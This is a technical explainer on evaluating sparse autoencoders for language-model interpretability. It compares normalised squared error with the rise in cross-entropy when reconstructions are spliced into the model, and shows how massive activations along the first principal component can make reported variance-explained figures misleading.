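# Evaluating sparse autoencoders by downstream loss and normalised squared error

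## What does a sparse autoencoder reconstruct, and what counts as success?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to break a language model's internal state into parts. Its input is an *activation*, the vector of numbers the model produces at one layer for one token of text. The SAE represents this vector as a short list of active components, each with its own fixed direction, and adds them together to approximate the original. This approximation is called the *reconstruction*. Researchers hope that the components match things a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers, two examples from early work on a one-layer model. The reconstruction is never exact, and most of what follows is about how to tell whether the error is harmless.

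Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that sparse autoencoders failed to beat simple baselines at detecting known concepts and at steering a model in two large evaluations in 2025, and that Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave the research lower priority. They still defend the method as a way to discover concepts that nobody has specified beforehand. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still uses sparse autoencoders, drawing on Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders and related tools that Google released for all Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

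### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the usual architecture, starts by looking up a vector for each token, the token's embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward block (or MLP) then processes each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes for layer $\ell$ as

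$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The running sum $h$ is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but that every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers can train an autoencoder on the residual stream, or on the output of a single attention or feed-forward block before that output joins the sum.

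After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores $s_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The standard measure of prediction quality is *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that training maximises the likelihood of a body of text, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy.

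Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary reads "The capital of France is", and the true next token is "Paris". If the logits are 2 for "Paris" and 0 for each of the other two tokens, the probability of "Paris" is $e^2/(e^2+1+1) \approx 0.79$, and the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.79 \approx 0.24$ nats. If disturbing an activation halfway through the model lowers the "Paris" logit to 1, the probability drops to about 0.58 and the cross-entropy rises by 0.31 nats to 0.55. In general, an average increase of $\delta$ nats multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct token by $e^{-\delta}$, so an increase of 0.1 nats lowers that probability by roughly a tenth.

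### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

Researchers look for directions in a model's activations because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesised cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. The directions then interfere, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that superposition is worthwhile only if few of the concepts are present at a time. If models work this way, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Recovering that set is an old problem in signal processing called sparse dictionary learning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer with this aim.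 Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a summary of the same work, reports that a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features.

For an activation $x$ with $d$ dimensions, the encoder computes a code $z$ with $M$ entries, and the decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the code:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

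The entries of $z$ are the *latents*. Latent $i$ multiplies column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of directions plus a bias, $\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$, where most of the weights are zero. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" for what the autoencoder has learned and "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself may represent. The distinction is useful because whether latents and features coincide is an open question.

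A sparse autoencoder's code is much longer than its input, but only a limited number of the code's entries, called latents, can be non-zero, whereas an ordinary autoencoder compresses by making the code shorter than the input. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The intuition, according to Peng and colleagues, is that a whole corpus may touch on an enormous number of concepts, while any single piece of it contains few.

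The function $\sigma$ selects the active latents. Three versions are common:

- ReLU keeps every positive value and sets the negative ones to zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets all the others to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a positive threshold, which training sets separately for each latent.

If four latents have the values 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 before selection, ReLU leaves three active, TopK with $k=2$ leaves two, and JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1.5 leaves only the first.

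Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds to make a loss small over billions of activations. In its general form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

squared error plus a penalty $S$ on codes with too much in them, where $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Under TopK the penalty disappears, since the selection rule already fixes the number of active latents, and squared error remains, sometimes with an auxiliary term that revives latents which have stopped activating. ReLU autoencoders usually take $S(z) = \sum_i |z_i|$, the L1 penalty, which has a useful gradient but charges for the size of a latent as well as for its presence.

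A case with one latent shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose the activation is $a$ times a unit vector, and the latent can reconstruct it perfectly by multiplying that same vector by a value $z = a$. The loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, and setting its derivative to zero gives $z = a - \lambda/2$. The reconstruction has the right direction but is too short, and the resulting squared error of $\lambda^2/4$ is due entirely to the penalty. Gao and colleagues checked for this shrinkage in trained autoencoders by freezing the choice of latents and re-optimising their values. The values tended to increase in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK ones.

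Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoid the problem in JumpReLU autoencoders by penalising the *number* of active latents directly. With one latent, activating it incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ and reproduces $a$ exactly, while leaving it inactive incurs no penalty but gives an error of $a^2$. The latent is therefore worth activating when $a^2 > \lambda$, and it then keeps its full value. This penalty is awkward to optimise because a count does not change smoothly with the threshold, so they have to approximate the gradient.

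In none of these variants does the loss refer to the language model's predictions. The standard autoencoder learns from activations alone.

### Fewer latents, more error

The usual measure of sparsity is *L0*, the average number of active latents per token. Lowering it tends to make the reconstruction less accurate. Suppose an activation equals 3.0 times one direction plus 1.2 times a second plus 0.4 times a third, where the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. With three active latents, the squared error can be zero. With two, the lowest possible error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, from dropping the smallest term. With one, it is $0.16 + 1.44 = 1.6$, out of a total squared length of 10.6. Real dictionaries have far more directions than dimensions, so the directions overlap and the errors don't add up this simply, but the trade-off is the same.

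Gao and colleagues measured how strong it is. They trained TopK autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted the remaining error as a function of the number of latents $M$ and the number active, $k$:

$$L(M,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln M \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln M} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}.$$

The error is normalised so that 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means no better than always guessing the mean activation. For an autoencoder with about a million latents, the formula gives roughly 0.36 at $k = 32$ and 0.28 at $k = 128$. The second term does not depend on $M$, the number of latents, so if the fit held at every size, extra latents would not remove the error it contributes, which is about 0.20 at $k = 32$. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the activation may be unstructured noise, which no dictionary of modest size could capture.

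Researchers want a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct activations with low error while using few active latents and a dictionary of manageable size. Low error is easy to achieve if either is unlimited. An infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by keeping one direction for each possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from it. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as $k$, the number of active latents, approaches the number of dimensions, because 768 independent directions can build any vector in a 768-dimensional space. At realistic settings of width and sparsity, some error remains.

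Reconstruction error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sparsity level. An autoencoder with 160 active latents should have lower error than one with 40, even if its design is worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a series of JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, all with about 131,000 latents, and varied $\lambda$ or $k$ to get a range of sparsity levels. (Gated autoencoders use a separate gate to decide which latents are active.) They then plotted fidelity against L0 for each type. At any given L0, JumpReLU gave more faithful reconstructions than Gated autoencoders and matched or slightly beat TopK.

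Comparisons of squared error also need to account for width, the number of latents. Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare autoencoders of different widths this way, because a larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach. L0 is an average over tokens, so autoencoders with the same L0 can differ in how many latents they use on each token. A TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 50 uses 50 latents on every token, while a JumpReLU autoencoder with the same L0 may use 10 on one token and 200 on another.

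### Error on the activation, error in the predictions

At a fixed L0, reconstruction error can be measured on the activation or on the model's output. The activation measure is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, averaged over many tokens and divided by a baseline to make it comparable across layers and models. The output measure is the rise in next-token cross-entropy when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ in the forward pass and the later layers run on it. Lieberum and colleagues report both, with the rise in cross-entropy as their primary metric and the normalised squared error as a secondary one. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) also treats the rise in cross-entropy as the main metric, and notes that this doesn't match ordinary training, where squared error is the only reconstruction loss.

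The mismatch matters because researchers use the latents to explain what the model does. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model picks a plural verb. She lists the latents that are active on the subject of the sentence and traces which of them affect the verb. Her list accounts for $\hat{x}$, but the model ran on $x = \hat{x} + e$, where $e$ is the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A later layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ therefore computes $W\hat{x} + We$. If the information about grammatical number is in $e$, no latent on her list will show it. Karvonen warns that a large $e$ can hide the signal in circuit analysis, which traces a model's computation from component to component.

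The length of $e$ does not show whether that has happened. Let an activation be $(3, 1)$, and let the next layer use only the second number. The reconstructions $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$ both have a squared error of 1, but only the first keeps the number the layer uses. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a general version of this, in which two reconstructions from the same decoder have the same squared error and the same L0, yet each preserves some quantity better than the other does. The proof uses two-dimensional vectors and shows only that such pairs exist, not how often the problem occurs in trained autoencoders.

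Lieberum and colleagues found that normalised squared error was roughly comparable for autoencoders trained on the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs, but the rise in cross-entropy was consistently larger for the residual stream. They conjecture that a single block contributes only a small fraction of the stream, so even a bad reconstruction of its output barely changes what later layers receive. Suppose a block's output is a tenth as long as the residual stream, so its squared length is a hundredth of the stream's. An autoencoder with a normalised squared error of 30 per cent on that output then introduces an error of 0.3 per cent of the stream's squared length. The same 30 per cent error on the residual stream itself is a hundred times larger, and everything the earlier layers have computed has to pass through that reconstruction.

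## Why is squared error normalised, and what can the normalised figure hide?

The squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction depends on how long the activation is. Suppose a copy of a language model has residual stream vectors ten times as long as the original's, and its later layers divide whatever they read by ten. The copy makes the same predictions. An autoencoder for the original works just as well on the copy if it divides its input by ten and multiplies its output by ten, but its mean squared error (MSE) rises a hundredfold, because $\lVert 10x - 10\hat{x}\rVert^2 = 100\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$.

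Activation lengths differ between real models by far more than a factor of ten. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on four models of one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The median activation length differed between the models by three orders of magnitude, so squared errors of the same relative size would differ by a factor of about a million.

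Raw errors can also rank two autoencoders the wrong way round. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders of the same design on the middle layers of several models. Calculated from their figures, the MSE is about 570 for GPT-2 and about 380 for the open research model Pythia-1.4B. As a share of the activations' variance, however, GPT-2's error is smaller, at 0.44 per cent against 0.86 per cent. The same problem occurs between layers of one model, because each block adds to the residual stream and changes its length.

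### Dividing by the error of a constant guess

The usual remedy is to compare the error with that of a trivial method. Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{normalised MSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

The denominator is the variance of the activations, summed over all dimensions. With this denominator, the normalised error is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), and one minus the FVU is the *explained variance*. Multiplying all activations by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the scale cancels. Summing over dimensions gives the same result as averaging, provided the numerator and denominator are treated the same way.

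Normalised squared error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always guessing the mean. A value above 1 means that the reconstruction is on average further from the activation than the mean is, and explained variance is negative. This should be rare on data like the training data, since an autoencoder can reach 1 by learning the mean as its decoder bias and adding nothing to it. A value above 1 therefore suggests that the training run failed or that the test data is unlike the training data.

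Test data of the second kind can look ordinary. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 autoencoder after removing every activation that lay more than ten times the median distance from the mean. On the tokens that pass this filter, its FVU was 0.093, slightly better than the 0.094 of an autoencoder trained on everything. Including the one or two tokens in a hundred that the filter removes raised its FVU to 3.5.

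Explained variance gives the same information as FVU, but ratios of explained variance can make a loss of accuracy look small. Ognev and colleagues built one dictionary for all four of their models, and report that it retains 96.6 per cent of the explained variance of separate autoencoders, 0.803 against 0.831 on average. The unexplained variance, however, rose by about 17 per cent, from 0.169 to 0.197. For the Gemma model alone, explained variance fell from 0.868 to 0.821, which means 36 per cent more error.

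### Different formulas under the same name

Not everyone who reports a normalised error subtracts the mean. The uncentred version divides by $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2$, which amounts to comparing the autoencoder with a constant guess of zero. The two denominators are related by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2,$$

so the uncentred figure is never the larger one, and it can be much smaller if the activations share a large common offset. Suppose the mean activation has a squared length of 9, the variance is 1 and the MSE is 0.3. The centred error is $0.3/1 = 0.30$ and the uncentred error is $0.3/10 = 0.03$. An autoencoder that had learned the mean and nothing else would have an MSE of 1. Its centred score would be 1, but its uncentred score would be 0.10, which looks respectable.

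A centred score also depends on which data supply the mean. Delisle and Tan use the mean of the training activations. If the test activations have a different mean, the denominator includes the squared distance between the two means as well as the variance, so the FVU is slightly lower than it would be with the test data's own mean.

Averaging over tokens allows another choice. One can add up the errors of all tokens and divide by the sum of their squared lengths (a pooled ratio), or compute a ratio for each token and average the ratios. Take two tokens whose activations have squared lengths of 100 and 1, with squared errors of 1 and 0.5. The pooled ratio is $1.5/101 \approx 0.015$. The per-token ratios are 0.01 and 0.50, and their mean is 0.255, seventeen times as large. The pooled ratio is itself a weighted average of the per-token ratios, in which each token's weight is its squared length:

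$$\frac{100}{101}\times 0.01 + \frac{1}{101}\times 0.50 \approx 0.015.$$

The long activation has 99 per cent of the weight, so the poor reconstruction of the short one barely affects the pooled figure. Pooling is the right choice for measuring the share of total variance that the autoencoder captures. The mean of ratios weights all tokens equally, but a single token with a denominator close to zero can make the mean extremely large.

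Ognev and colleagues state that they train on the uncentred mean of per-token ratios and evaluate with a pooled, centred figure. A change that lowers the training loss could therefore make the evaluation score worse. They also note that at the layer they chose, about 85 per cent of the way through each network, their four models have no outlier activations that could distort a variance-weighted measure.

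Before computing anything, Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the average of its own entries and scale the result to length one. The autoencoder receives only these rescaled vectors, and the error is computed on them. If we ignore the subtraction, both activations in the two-token example would have length one, their squared errors would become 0.01 and 0.50, and the long activation would lose its advantage. The drawback is that the score no longer depends on the activation's length. Anyone who wants to put the reconstruction back into the language model has to save the original length and average and restore them afterwards.

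### A few enormous activations

Weighting tokens by squared length matters when activations differ substantially in length, as they do in many language models. *Massive activations* are very large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan attribute them to early feed-forward layers and link them to attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive much of the attention from later positions regardless of their meaning.

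Because these activations all point in nearly the same direction, they can dominate the variance even if they are rare. Suppose ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, and one token in a hundred carries an extra vector of length 100, always in the same direction. This adds a variance of $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 100^2 = 99$ along that direction, so 99 per cent of all variance now lies along a single line in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The direction of greatest variance is called the *first principal component*, or PC1.

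If the outliers sit at the start of a text, the score depends on how long the texts are. Delisle and Tan scored one published autoencoder for Pythia-160M on the same kind of text cut into pieces of different lengths. The FVU was 0.024 with pieces of 128 tokens and 0.119 with pieces of 2,049 tokens. A larger share of the tokens in short pieces are first tokens, and PC1 accounted for 88 per cent of the variance with short pieces and 33 per cent with long ones. Outside PC1, the autoencoder left 19 per cent of the variance unexplained on the short pieces and 18 per cent on the long ones. A researcher could therefore report that the same autoencoder explains 98 or 88 per cent of the variance, depending on the context length chosen.

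Leaving out the first token is a common precaution, but it works only for some models. The table gives PC1's share of the variance in the middle layer, which Delisle and Tan measured on passages of at most 128 tokens. Special tokens are markers that the tokeniser adds, such as one for the start of a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
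| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position nearly eliminates the dominant direction in GPT-2 and Llama. The direction remains in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen because outliers also occur elsewhere in the text. The effect can also depend on the input format, even for the same model. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without its start-of-text marker, PC1 still accounted for 91 per cent of the variance after they dropped the first position.

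### Separating the dominant direction from the rest

Delisle and Tan measured how much reconstruction error this direction hides. They trained TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents on the residual stream in the middle of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text per model. They subtracted the mean activation but did not rescale the activations. The dictionaries were small, with four latents per activation dimension, and each passage had at most 128 tokens. For nine of the models, they compared the error along PC1 with the error in all other directions.

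The comparison relies on Pythagoras' theorem. Split the error $x-\hat{x}$ into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The variance splits in the same way. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

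where $\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ is the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1, and $\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ is the unexplained fraction of the variance in all other directions, which they call content variance.

Suppose $w_1 = 0.99$, as in the calculation with one outlier in a hundred, and the autoencoder reproduces PC1 perfectly but leaves 30 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained. The total normalised error is $0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 0.30 = 0.003$, so the researcher reports 99.7 per cent of variance explained. If the autoencoder had reproduced only PC1, the researcher would still report 99 per cent.

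The trained autoencoders come close to this case. Their error along PC1 is negligible, so the content error is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported error, to within 0.2 per cent in all nine models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 has 99.89 per cent of the variance, so the factor is about 890, and reconstruction outside PC1 can add at most 0.11 percentage points to the score. The autoencoders explain 99.96 per cent of the total variance but leave 33.0 per cent of the content variance unexplained.

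The language model needs PC1, which is arguably a reason to credit an autoencoder for reconstructing it. When Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's PC1 component with its overall average, cross-entropy rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. But when they used the average for each token position instead, Llama's cross-entropy did not change to three decimal places, and GPT-2's rose by only 0.004 nats. In these two models, a short list of constants can therefore replace PC1 with almost no effect on cross-entropy, and finding those constants doesn't require a dictionary of latents. In Qwen, however, cross-entropy still rose to 4.44 nats.

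PC1 also carries little of the information that interpretability researchers usually look for. Simple classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion averaged 80.0 per cent accuracy on GPT-2's activations, with or without PC1, but 38 per cent on PC1 alone, not far above guessing. Delisle and Tan found the same pattern in the other models they tested, which gives some support to their calling the remaining directions "content".

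Subtracting a separate mean for each position would remove those constants from the denominator. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) does this in experiments on synthetic text that study how activations at different positions correlate, and also divides by the spread at each position. The MSE at each position would then equal the FVU there, so a first token would count no more than any other. This would not help where outliers appear at unpredictable positions.

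PC1 also undermines comparisons between layers, which normalisation is supposed to allow. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for about 10 per cent of the variance after the first block, 93 per cent a few blocks later, and 45 per cent near the end. Autoencoders that reproduced PC1 perfectly and left 15 per cent of the content variance unexplained at every layer would have an FVU of 0.135 after the first block and 0.010 at the layer where PC1 is strongest. This would look like a thirteenfold improvement, even though they reconstructed the content equally well at both layers. In untrained copies of the model, PC1 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variance at every layer, so its dominance develops during training.

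An experiment on an image model, DINOv2, comes closest to a test of cause and effect. The model has outliers on some patches of an image, and the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 96 per cent of the variance. An autoencoder had a total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.343. Delisle and Tan then redirected the output of 50 neurons that produce the outliers to an extra token, which they left out of the data. PC1's share of the variance fell to 4 per cent. A newly trained autoencoder had a total FVU of 0.415, more than thirty times as high as before, and a content FVU of 0.429, a quarter higher than before.

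Content errors of 14 per cent in GPT-2 and 33 per cent in Qwen are still lower than simpler methods achieve. As a baseline, Delisle and Tan computed all the principal components and, for each token, kept the 64 outside PC1 with the largest coefficients. This left 36 per cent of the content variance unexplained in GPT-2 and 47 per cent in Qwen.

### Taking PC1 out before training

In their correction, which they call PC1 bypass, they train the autoencoder on activations with the PC1 component removed. When they use the autoencoder, they add the exact PC1 component and the mean back to its output. The language model still gets the signal it depends on, and the latents only have to reconstruct the other directions.

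The table shows content FVU and loss increase for standard autoencoders and for bypass. The loss increase is the rise in cross-entropy, in nats, when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

| Model | PC1 share | Total FVU, standard | Content FVU, standard → bypass | Loss increase, standard → bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 → 0.218 (−33.9%) | 0.115 → 0.065 (−43.8%) |
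| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 → 0.137 (−2.2%) | 0.081 → 0.074 (−8.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 → 0.243 (−4.9%) | 0.089 → 0.086 (−3.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 → 0.223 (−1.6%) | 0.108 → 0.097 (−10.4%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 → 0.278 (−1.9%) | 0.238 → 0.213 (−10.6%) |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 → 0.147 (−1.4%) | 0.159 → 0.147 (−7.8%) |
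| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 → 0.112 (−0.9%) | 0.176 → 0.175 (−0.6%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 → 0.206 (−1.2%) | 0.089 → 0.084 (−4.7%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 → 0.215 (−0.8%) | 0.080 → 0.078 (−2.8%) |

Total FVU is a poor guide to both loss increase and content FVU in these nine models. It is highest for Gemma-2-9B, which has the smallest loss increase, and lowest for Qwen, which has the highest content FVU. Content FVU doesn't predict the loss increase across models either, since Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU but the second-highest loss increase.

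Bypass makes a large difference only for Qwen. In the other eight models it lowers content error by less than 5 per cent, and for Pythia-70M it barely changes either measure. Outside Qwen, the main benefits of isolating PC1 are a score that isn't misleading and latents that recur more reliably across training runs.

The smaller gains in loss need some caution too, because they come from one training run per model and about 18,000 predictions each. In another comparison, Delisle and Tan averaged three runs on a smaller test set. GPT-2's cross-entropy with the reconstruction in place was then 4.1144 nats for both kinds of autoencoder, without the 8 per cent improvement shown in the table. Qwen's still fell, from 2.505 to 2.462.

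Bypass also has a slight advantage because it stores a PC1 coefficient for each token in addition to its 64 latents. With 63 latents, for 64 numbers in total, it kept 99 per cent of its improvement in content error on Qwen and between 68 and 80 per cent on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B.

Qwen probably gains so much because of how standard autoencoders use their latents. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents overlap noticeably with PC1 in Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, which leaves little capacity for anything else. On ordinary tokens, the autoencoders use about three such latents for GPT-2, about one for Pythia-1.4B and 27 for Qwen. Removing PC1 from the input therefore frees a large share of the active latents on every token in Qwen, but on very few tokens in the other two models.

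Even so, two thirds of Qwen's improvement comes from the 1.9 per cent of tokens with massive activations. Removing PC1 reduces their influence but does not eliminate it, because content FVU is still pooled across tokens and these tokens also have very large errors outside PC1. In the three-run comparison, Qwen's standard autoencoder had a content FVU of 0.323 on all tokens and 0.278 on ordinary ones.

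Selecting by total FVU can mean rejecting the better autoencoder, as it would have with another treatment, whitening. Whitening rescales the principal components before training so that most of them have roughly equal variance, and the researcher reverses the rescaling afterwards. On Qwen, it lowered content error by 39 per cent. It also lowered the cross-entropy with the reconstruction in place from 2.505 to 2.465, about as much as bypass did with the same number of coefficients. But total FVU rose to 2.4 times the standard autoencoder's value.

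### Which released dictionaries are affected?

Most people who work with sparse autoencoders download them, so Delisle and Tan ran the same comparison on published collections. They report the ratio of content FVU to total FVU. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal and the headline figure hides nothing.

Content FVU is close to total FVU in three collections, with median ratios between 1.02 and 1.05: OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 (Gao et al.), Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B, and the original Gemma Scope for Gemma 2. Rescaling activations to length one keeps the ratio low for the GPT-2 dictionaries. The same dictionary has a ratio of 1.03 on rescaled activations and 10.9 in the model's original units. The evaluation of Llama Scope excludes start-of-text tokens, where Llama's outliers occur. Gemma Scope's evaluation excludes them too, but its median hides some higher ratios. The ratio is 1.56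 in the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, where an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 110 has a total FVU of 0.146 and a content FVU of 0.227.

Gemma Scope 2 is more affected, with a median ratio of 2.1 on Gemma-3-1B, its only model in the comparison. A dictionary from the middle of the network with about 16,000 latents explains 88 per cent of the total variance but 73 per cent of the content variance. This distortion is much smaller than Qwen's factor of 890, but it can still reverse a comparison between two collections if one of them has little variance along PC1.

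The developers of Qwen Scope, a collection for the Qwen 3 models, removed activations of extreme length before training but did not publish the cutoff, so users don't know which tokens were left out. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, and in the early and middle layers each cutoff removed about 0.8 per cent of tokens. The ratio was about 1.03 without those tokens and ranged from 92 to 220 with them included.

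Skipping the token filter can make an autoencoder look worse or better, depending on the layer. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, with 50 active latents, the total FVU was 0.24 on filtered tokens and 1.02 on all tokens, so a user who skipped the filter would conclude that the autoencoder was useless. At layer 18, with 100 active latents, the total FVU was 0.28 on filtered tokens and 0.15 on all tokens. Skipping the filter there nearly halves the measured error, even though the content FVU on all tokens is above 15.

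Rescaling improves the score more than it improves the autoencoder. When Delisle and Tan trained Qwen-2.5-7B autoencoders on activations rescaled as in the GPT-2 work and then restored the original lengths, content FVU was 0.47, compared with 0.32 for standard training. Cross-entropy with the reconstruction in place was 2.66 nats, compared with 2.50. An error that is small relative to a massive activation becomes large in absolute terms when the activation's original length is restored, and the later layers of the language model receive it at full size.

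## What does splicing a reconstruction into the model measure?

Measuring how a reconstruction changes the model's predictions means *splicing* it into a forward pass in place of the original activation.

### The procedure

The comparison takes two runs of the model on the same text.

1. Pick text that the autoencoder did not train on, and cut it into passages.
2. Run the unmodified model. At each position, store the cross-entropy loss on the token that actually comes next. To compute the KL divergence, keep the whole next-token distribution $p$ as well.
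3. Run the model again on the same passages. At the chosen site, pass the activation $x$ through the autoencoder, undo any rescaling, and write the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in its place. Every later layer then runs on $\hat{x}$.
4. Store the loss and the distribution $q$ from this second run.
5. At each position, subtract the first loss from the second. Average the differences, leaving out padding and the last position of each passage, which has no next token.

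The result is the *loss increase*. Over $N$ positions, where $y_t$ is the token that follows position $t$, it equals

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \big[\ln p_t(y_t) - \ln q_t(y_t)\big].$$

Gao and colleagues call the change in loss from splicing in a reconstruction "delta cross-entropy", and Delisle and Tan call it "splice cost". Gao and colleagues subtract the model's ordinary loss because that loss remains even when the reconstruction is perfect. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same procedure on held-out sequences but converts the result into loss recovered, a score relative to deleting the activation.

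The *KL divergence* compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary, whichever token comes next:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

again averaged over positions. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Splicing in the original activation instead of a reconstruction should make both measures zero, which is a quick way to test the code.

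### Choices that change the result

The loss increase depends on where the splice happens. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate TopK autoencoder on the residual stream after each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, all with the same dictionary size and 64 active latents. The loss increase was 0.070 nats at layer 3, 0.114 at layer 11 and 0.389 at layer 15, the last layer. Splicing into the output of a single attention or feed-forward block usually raises the loss less than splicing into the residual stream, as Lieberum and colleagues found.

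A researcher can splice in reconstructions at every position or at just one. With every position spliced, later attention layers also use the reconstructions of earlier tokens, so errors from 100 reconstructions can affect the prediction at position 100. Splicing at one position isolates the effect of one reconstruction on the prediction there and at later positions. After the last layer, the choice makes no difference to the prediction at a spliced position, because no attention layers remain to carry errors between positions.

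Whether to splice at the first token and whether to count the loss there are separate decisions that are easy to confuse. Later positions often attend heavily to the first token, so a bad reconstruction of it can affect their predictions even if the loss at the first token is left out of the average. Keeping the original activation there prevents this. For squared error, dropping a token from the average is enough to remove its influence completely.

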